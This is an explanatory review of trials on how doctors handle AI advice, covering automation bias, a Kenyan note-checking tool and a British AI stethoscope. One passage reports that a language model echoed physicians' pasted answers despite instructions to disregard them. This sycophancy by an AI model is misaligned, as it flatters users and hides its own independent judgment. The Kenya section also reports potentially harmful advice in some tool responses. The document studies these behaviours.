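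Some designs make checking easier. According to epocrates, MedAgentBrief links each statement to the note it came from, so a reviewer can verify a doubtful drug dose without searching through the record. The links don't help with omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians concentrate on where serious errors cluster: allergies and drugs, examinations that couldn't have happened, the patient's identity, a missing diagnosis, and plans recorded as already done. A hospital can also check a sample of notes. Taylor's doctors needed a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form, which is too long to spend on every note but practical for one in twenty.

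These tools may also make doctors' work less tiring. The Stanford physicians saved little time, but their average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, and the researchers think revising a draft is less tiring than starting from a blank page. They warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients. In the study of several health systems, clinicians with scribes were already seeing about one extra patient every two weeks. Andrews worries that fuller schedules also leave doctors less time to review the drafts.

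## Chatbot advice on diagnosis: whether physicians notice wrong answers

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder for a doctor to check than an AI-written note, which the doctor can compare with a conversation they remember. Doctors usually ask a chatbot for a diagnosis because they are unsure of the answer, and they can test its suggestion only against the facts of the case and their own knowledge. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis from those same facts.

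To study whether physicians notice wrong answers, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are written cases with a known answer. Vignettes let them control what the AI advises and compare many doctors on the same case. But vignettes leave out the patient, which matters a good deal when interpreting the results.

### A trial with planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to measure how far physicians follow wrong advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six case vignettes. For each case, they could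 read or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and use conventional reference sources.

Half the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the doctors' answers without knowing which group each doctor was in, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps.

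| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group received sound advice in three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be 28 points rather than 14. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the doctors who read them, the loss among those doctors would be about 40 points.

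The 20 hours of training evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may exist because good advice improved the doctors' performance, as in the mammography experiment with planted errors.

### Is the AI to blame, or any wrong information?

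Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. On this reading, a mistaken referral letter or a confident but mistaken colleague could have misled physicians in a similar way, and the result isn't evidence of automation bias in particular.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to give two groups of doctors the same wrong text, telling one group that it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a colleague. If the doctors who thought it came from a chatbot made more errors, automation bias would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to test correct advice under both labels, since doctors may give AI more weight whether it is right or wrong, and to include a group that received no advice. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment with much of this design.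 Radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine saw chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice that appeared to come from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. A version for chatbots would have to use the long, fluent explanations that language models write, because the fluency may help persuade doctors.

The best remedy depends on why doctors accept wrong answers. If they defer to AI because it is AI, telling them how often it errs might help. If they accept wrong information from any source, teaching them about AI will probably do little, and it would be better to reduce the number of wrong answers or mark the doubtful ones. In either case, a hospital that relies on its physicians to catch the errors will miss some of them.

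### When fallible advice helps on average

Qazi's team chose the error rate, so their trial can't tell us whether a chatbot that errs at its ordinary rate is worth consulting. Advice improves a doctor's accuracy on average if:

accuracy of the advice × gain from right advice > error rate of the advice × loss from wrong advice

Suppose that, compared with no advice, right advice raises a doctor's chance of being correct by 10 percentage points (the gain) and wrong advice lowers it by 30 (the loss).

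| Share of advice that is right | Gain | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 points | 3 points | +6 points |
| 75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 60% | 6 points | 12 points | −6 points |

The break-even accuracy is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, or 30 ÷ (10 + 30) = 75%. Doctors with more expertise gain less from right advice because they already know most of the answers. If the gain is only 4 points and the loss is still 30, the advice has to be right 88% of the time to be worth having.

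A recent experiment supplies real values. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are detailed enough to work out where the improvement came from:

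| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When it was right, the physicians' accuracy rose by 16 points (from 473 correct answers to 577, out of 644). When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 18 points (from 48 to 31, out of 92). At those rates, the advice would improve physicians' overall accuracy if CORA were right more than about 53% of the time. If each error it induced did twice as much harm as each correction prevented, the threshold would be about 70%, still well below CORA's actual accuracy.

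The gain may be somewhat inflated. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, and some physicians might have corrected themselves anyway. The multiple-choice format also made right advice easy to recognise, because the correct answer was already on the screen.

The table also suggests why trials with planted errors look worse. When CORA was right, 73% of the physicians' own first answers were right, compared with 52% when CORA was wrong. The software's natural mistakes tended to fall on questions that the doctors also found hard, so it had fewer right answers to change to wrong ones. A researcher who plants an error can put it in a case that most doctors would have solved.

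### Correct advice that doctors reject

In this experiment, physicians ended up with more wrong answers by rejecting CORA's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. In 61 decisions, a physician with a wrong answer saw the right one from CORA and didn't take it, while only 23 decisions went from right to wrong.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, compared physicians who could use ChatGPT with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to Daily Briefing (2024), the 50 participants worked through up to six cases from a set that researchers had used since the 1990s but never published, so ChatGPT could not have learned the answers in training. Access to ChatGPT did not significantly change the physicians' scores. ChatGPT alone outscored both groups, with a median of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians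 using conventional resources.

One proposed explanation was inexperience with generative AI. About a third of those physicians had never used it, and many may not have known how to ask for what they needed. But doctors also reject advice they don't have to prompt for. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read ultrasound scans of the heart for a badly narrowed valve, with and without an AI tool's opinion. None consistently accepted the tool's recommendation, and accuracy generally improved most for those who accepted it more often. Only two of the five improved significantly. The average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883, a difference that could be due to chance.

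Some specialists have gained more. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18%. The pathologists also agreed with each other more often, but this is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy because they could agree by all copying the same mistakes.

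A general warning to be sceptical of AI will lead doctors to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The same trade-off occurs when a higher threshold for a positive test result reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. To reduce both kinds of error, doctors need some way of telling which answers to doubt.

### Which opinion should come first

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for the rule that doctors must commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

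In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner on the cases that Goh's team had used. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to get its opinion either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the software could then set out where the two opinions agreed and differed, and criticise each diagnosis.

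| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders clearly beat conventional resources. The trial was too small to detect a difference of 3 points between them. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts that would affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. They also worked a little faster. Among participants who followed the instructions, a case took 631 seconds with the AI first and 723 with the physician first.

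The result may have been weaker partly because the second opinion wasn't independent. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial ones 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. Language models tend to agree with their users, and a second opinion can't correct mistakes that it repeats. Everett's trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if the AI received only the case.

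Even so, the second opinion raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The model was also fairly accurate, so the doctors had few wrong answers to resist.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a tool gets steadily worse. In the study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. An AI system gave a recommendation on each one. The participants had read that it was 96% accurate, but the researchers set it to be right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answers.

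The average accuracy of participants with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, they did worse than people listening unaided, whose accuracy stayed roughly level. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, although with 24 people in each group that gap on its own could be chance. Only six of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

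The test conditions were harsh. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, few had used such digital recordings before, and the accuracy of real tools rarely falls from 90% to zero within an hour. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and picture, so it is unclear which problem caused the confusion. Still, the result casts doubt on the expectation that doctors will notice a tool is failing because they disagree with its answers.

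### Why a first opinion may or may not protect the doctor

A first opinion protects against bad advice only if the doctor has good reason to stick to it. The heart-sound participants rated their listening skills as middling, and they believed the machine was right 96% of the time. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently of a tool that really is that accurate. When the two disagree about whether a sound is normal, the odds that the tool is right are:

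(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1

Anyone who believed the stated accuracy would have had good reason to switch. The participants may have reasoned soundly throughout, but they started from a false number, and thinking about the recording first would not correct it. Their trust in the system fell over the four blocks, but so did their confidence in their own first answers, even though those answers were no worse.

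It also matters whether a doctor can check the advice. The heart-sound system gave a one-word recommendation, such as "abnormal", with no argument to examine, while the chatbot in Everett's trial gave reasons that a physician could compare with the case. A doctor who has already listed the evidence for a diagnosis is well placed to spot a bad argument against it.

Some decisions also allow a compromise. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Researchers measure the influence of advice in such tasks with a simple ratio:

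weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates usually reduces the error, so it is reasonable even for someone who can't tell which estimate is better. In a statistical model of the pathologists' final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as their own earlier one, and their performance improved overall. Averaging isn't possible when the choice is between two categories, such as a normal or an abnormal heart sound.

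Wrong advice also misled the pathologists, overturning a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried pathologists relied more on the software.

Doctors who answer before seeing an AI's advice can benefit from it even if they judge it poorly. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 specialists in China judged throat disease from a voice assessment, then reviewed their answers alongside an AI's. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, though they weren't clearly more likely to adopt the AI's recommendation when it was right than when it was wrong. They probably improved because the AI was right more often than they were when the two disagreed. For precancerous or malignant disease, their sensitivity rose from 54% to 75% while specificity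 fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%, which would be a good trade-off for most patients.

### Learning from outcomes

Doctors see what happens to their patients, which might expose a tool that keeps getting things wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

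The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
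|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians could have discovered that the labels were wrong, but their own treatment choices hid the error. They gave the drug to most of the patients they expected to benefit, saw 70% of those recover and credited the drug. To discover that it was useless, they would have had to leave enough "highly sensitive" patients untreated and compare the results, which few doctors would do with real patients outside a trial. This is a strong argument for institutional monitoring, since a hospital can compare outcomes across many doctors who made different choices.

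The experiments were artificial, since the physicians knew only each patient's label and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. The results also lend some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. An earlier version of the study found the same pattern among members of the public, without attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. Perhaps people put too much faith in any official-looking classification.

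### Warnings about particular answers

The most promising remedy so far is to point doctors to the specific answers they should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a second trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, this time using ChatGPT-5.1 (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

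The traffic light was more than a "nudge", because it gave physicians information about the case that the other group didn't have. It amounted to a second opinion from three other models. The researchers tested the light and the benchmark figure together, but the light probably accounted for most of the effect, since a single overall figure can't identify the three bad recommendations.

The trial may also overstate how well the method works. The other models had no reason to share errors that a researcher had planted. They might well share errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they learn from much of the same text, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer. A trial using ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how much this matters.

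A citation that seems to support a wrong answer can mislead physicians. In the CORA experiment, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the answer. When their own answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it. Chanda and colleagues note that these numbers are small and that they didn't vary citation quality experimentally, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Citations also helped physicians who started with a wrong answer, who adopted CORA's right one 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time otherwise.

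Explanations have had a similar problem. An explanation or citation helps a reviewer only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older experiment in which clinicians worked with a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy was 61.7% when they saw only its predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

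### A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool

The rationale for case-by-case review is that a clinician's check improves the output. CORA alone would have been right in 644 decisions and wrong in 92, but the physicians who made the final decisions were right in only 608. They gave the right answer in 31 of the decisions CORA got wrong, but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones.

The physicians weren't careless either. When they disagreed with CORA and one of them was right, they accepted 64% of its right answers and only 35% of its wrong ones. But CORA was right in 171 of those 219 disagreements. When advice is right that often, a reviewer has to be very good at telling right advice from wrong to do better than accepting everything. These physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors, so to match its accuracy they could have overruled only 31 of its right answers.

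A doctor who accepts a fixed share of the advice in disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, always ends up between their own accuracy and the tool's:

final accuracy = doctor's accuracy + share accepted × (tool's accuracy − doctor's accuracy)

A doctor who is right 70% of the time, uses a tool that is right 90% of the time and accepts half of its advice will be right 80% of the time. That is better for patients than the doctor alone, but worse than always following the tool. To beat both, the doctor has to accept right advice more readily than wrong advice by a wide enough margin. In the analysis of 52 studies mentioned at the start, fewer than half of the human-AI teams managed this.

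Reviewers have an even harder task when the model is better. On a larger set of similar questions, CORA scored 93% using GPT-5, which is now an old model. At that accuracy, 736 decisions would include about 52 errors. A reviewer who caught a third of them would add 17 right answers, but overruling just 17 of the 684 correct answers would cancel that benefit.

Whether such a review counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards: the doctor and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the doctor alone. The CORA physicians easily met the second standard but failed the first. The second is the right standard for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot, while the first is more relevant to whether a doctor should be able to overrule the chatbot.

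These trials don't show that hospitals should drop the reviewer. In a vignette, the doctor and the software get the same text, which someone has already checked and tidied up. In a clinic, the doctor may have noticed that the patient looks much sicker than the blood tests suggest, or may know that the drug list is out of date. The doctor's check is most valuable when it draws on such information. It would therefore make sense for a reviewer who is less accurate than the tool to focus on whether it had the right facts, and to be slower to overrule its reasoning when nobody disputes those facts. The trials also count every error equally, so they don't show whether the 31 rescued answers would have mattered more to patients than the 67 spoiled ones.

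Doctors could also respond to disagreement by getting more evidence, such as another test or a colleague's opinion. That protects patients from both kinds of mistake, but it takes time. The physicians and CORA disagreed in at least 30% of decisions. No clinic could refer that many cases to a colleague, so clinics would have to reserve the extra step for disagreements where a wrong choice could do serious harm.

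## Primary care: a note-checking tool in Kenya and an AI stethoscope in Britain

Trials on written cases can show that doctors' answers improve, but not that patients get better. Two large randomised trials, in Kenya and Britain, tested AI tools with patients in primary care. Neither found a significant effect on its main outcome. In Kenya, the tool ran in every visit and clinicians wrote better notes, but their patients did about as well as other clinicians' patients. In Britain, most practices hardly used the tool.

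### A tool that checks the clinician's notes

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to ask. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinician pressed a button, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, commented on the notes so far.

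Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because clinicians who are confident but wrong won't run it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 of these visits in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* and found a second problem. 7.8% of the tool's responses contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but on only 22% of the helpful advice. The 58% probably exaggerates how readily clinicians followed bad advice, though. An audit of the most serious cases found that in most of them the tool had left something out, for example by endorsing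 a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such a treatment stays in the final note if the clinician does nothing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, from January 2025, which runs without the clinician pressing a button. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs. Each time the clinician finishes one and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green is a tick that means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan as it is. Patients never see the model's output.

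AI Consult comments after the clinician has written down a decision, so the clinician forms an independent opinion first and does no extra work. A chatbot that answers first can influence that opinion. AI Consult also interrupts only when it rates the problem as serious. It is limited to the information in the record, although it can sometimes point out what to look for. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert noted his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She did, and heard an abnormal sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

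### Getting staff to respond

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right. It first considered checking the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because early testers waited after each entry in case an alert was coming. The first prompts also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that a busy clinic could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the prompts to avoid the alert fatigue familiar from hospitals.

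Even so, clinicians at first took little notice. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, so managers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Managers then appointed an enthusiast at each clinic to coach colleagues, and they sent clinicians their own rates and their rank among their peers. They also asked staff to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the drugs. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Engineers had meanwhile cut the model's response time to under three seconds, so the managers' measures may not explain the whole drop.

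### Fewer errors in the notes

Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study of this rollout, and OpenAI paid for it. It covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, who rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | After the push to use it |
|---|---|---|
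| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could be due to chance, but the later ones are well established. The later reductions amount to one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

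Treatment errors were more common when the last treatment check was red, but they were still common when it was green. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where that check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

The raters judged care from the notes, and the tool is designed to improve notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent reduction in errors may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care, because clinicians with the tool recorded questions or instructions that colleagues without it gave but didn't write down. The raters also often disagreed, and two physicians agreed on whether a treatment was wrong only modestly more often than they would by chance. Random disagreement wouldn't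 create a difference between the groups, but it does make the 57% uncertain.

Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached just under 40% of them. Of those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korom and colleagues also examined 12 safety reports and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant who died after the tool had issued a red alert recommending oxygen. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw the alert.

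### The randomised trial

A team from Penda and several research institutions, with funding from the Gates Foundation, then tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no part in the trial.

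The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Callers who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or been harmed by a missed diagnosis.

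Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

The two results probably conflict because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

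| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

Within each clinic, failures are a quarter less common with the tool. They are more common with it overall because more of the tool's patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted figure is therefore fairer, but it doesn't establish a benefit because the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

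The physicians also rated 2,000 sets of notes. Notes from clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a note may describe a better plan than the patient received. The researchers found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they examined. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the feverish patients in one subgroup, compared with 79% without it, and they were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

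The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 232 refusals were among them, clinicians had followed at least some of the advice in the other 484. Partly following good advice was a far bigger problem in these clinics than deferring to bad advice, which looks like the main danger in laboratory experiments with planted errors. The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often the tool showed green when it should have intervened.

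### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

Most errors in primary care do no visible harm within two weeks. In the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool. In the trial, treatment failed for only 2 of every 100 patients without it. So even if errors caused every failure, about 96% of the visits with an error ended without one. The tool prevented errors in about 7 visits per 100. If those errors were no more dangerous than the rest, preventing them would lower the failure rate by at most a quarter of a percentage point, from 2% to 1.75%.

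The trial was far too small to detect such a change, because its designers had planned for the tool to halve the failure rate. A standard formula gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group:

patients per group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level, and the researchers included the 1.5 to allow for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

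| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,000 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 52,000 |
| 2% | 1.75% | 138,000 |

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of about 139,000 people.

The tool may do better than this calculation assumes, since its red alerts are meant for the most dangerous errors. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, it cut diagnostic errors by 32%, twice the overall reduction. But a two-week trial could miss even an important benefit. If Njeri had sent the baby home, he might have seemed well on day 14, and untreated high blood pressure takes years to do damage.

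Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up by themselves. Patients' later behaviour can even make bad care look good. In the 2025 study, patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they got the medicine they wanted.

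The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. In that study, clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts. If some of them then joined the trial's control group, they may have brought better habits with them. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, which would help with errors that the tool overlooked, but less with sound alerts that clinicians only half-followed.

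A larger trial could settle whether there is a small benefit. Until then, the evidence supports using AI Consult as a cheap way to improve notes and probably decisions, and there is no sign so far that it harms patients. Penda's estimate that the tool would avert treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year does not mean that 29,000 patients would be spared an illness.

### An AI stethoscope that most practices gave up

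The British trial, TRICORDER, tested a stethoscope made by Eko Health. During an ordinary heart examination, it records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give a yes-or-no result for a weakly pumping heart (a common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease. Earlier detection would be valuable because doctors often diagnose heart failure only after an emergency admission. In an earlier test on more than 1,000 patients, the device detected heart failure with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%, according to Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*.

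Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. Together the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients. Over the next 12 months, practices with the device diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The practices with the device also showed no sign of catching more cases before the patient reached hospital.

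Doctors used the AI stethoscope for only 12,725 examinations, in practices with 701,933 patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after a year 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, blames this on the extra steps the stethoscope added to appointments and its poor connection to the electronic records.

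Penda solved a similar problem by removing its button. A stethoscope can't run in the background, because someone has to place it on a patient's chest. Its makers could still remove steps, such as by sending results straight to the patient's record, and a practice could track its use, as Penda's managers did.

False alarms may have discouraged doctors too. Two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. If the device was as accurate as in the earlier test, about 10% of the patients examined must have had the condition. If the rate were about 2%, as in the British population, only 9% of flags would be correct. The researchers sensibly advise using the device only on patients with symptoms, not in routine checks.

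### Comparing by assignment and by use

Eko Health (2026) announced a much more flattering result from the same trial. Among patients examined with the stethoscope, it reported, detection was 2.3 times as high for heart failure, 3.5 times for atrial fibrillation and 1.9 times for valve disease. It took these figures as evidence that the examinations improve early detection.

The two sets of results come from different comparisons. The trial's main analysis compared practices randomly assigned to receive the device with practices that weren't, and counted all their patients, whether or not anyone used it (an intention-to-treat analysis). Because the assignment was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Eko's figures compare patients who were examined with the device with patients who weren't, and doctors didn't choose whom to examine at random. They used the stethoscope when a patient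 was breathless or had swollen legs. Those patients were more likely to have heart disease and to get a diagnosis, whichever stethoscope the doctor used.

Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias by comparing patients of similar age and medical history. Kelshiker and colleagues describe the link between use and detection as independent, which usually means it remained after such adjustment. But the data rarely include a doctor's suspicion on seeing a patient struggle up the corridor, so adjustment usually can't account for it.

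A rough calculation suggests that the bias was large. If the device really multiplied detection by 2.3 among the patients examined, the increase across all the patients of those practices would be:

overall increase = share of diagnoses expected in examined patients without the device × (2.3 − 1)

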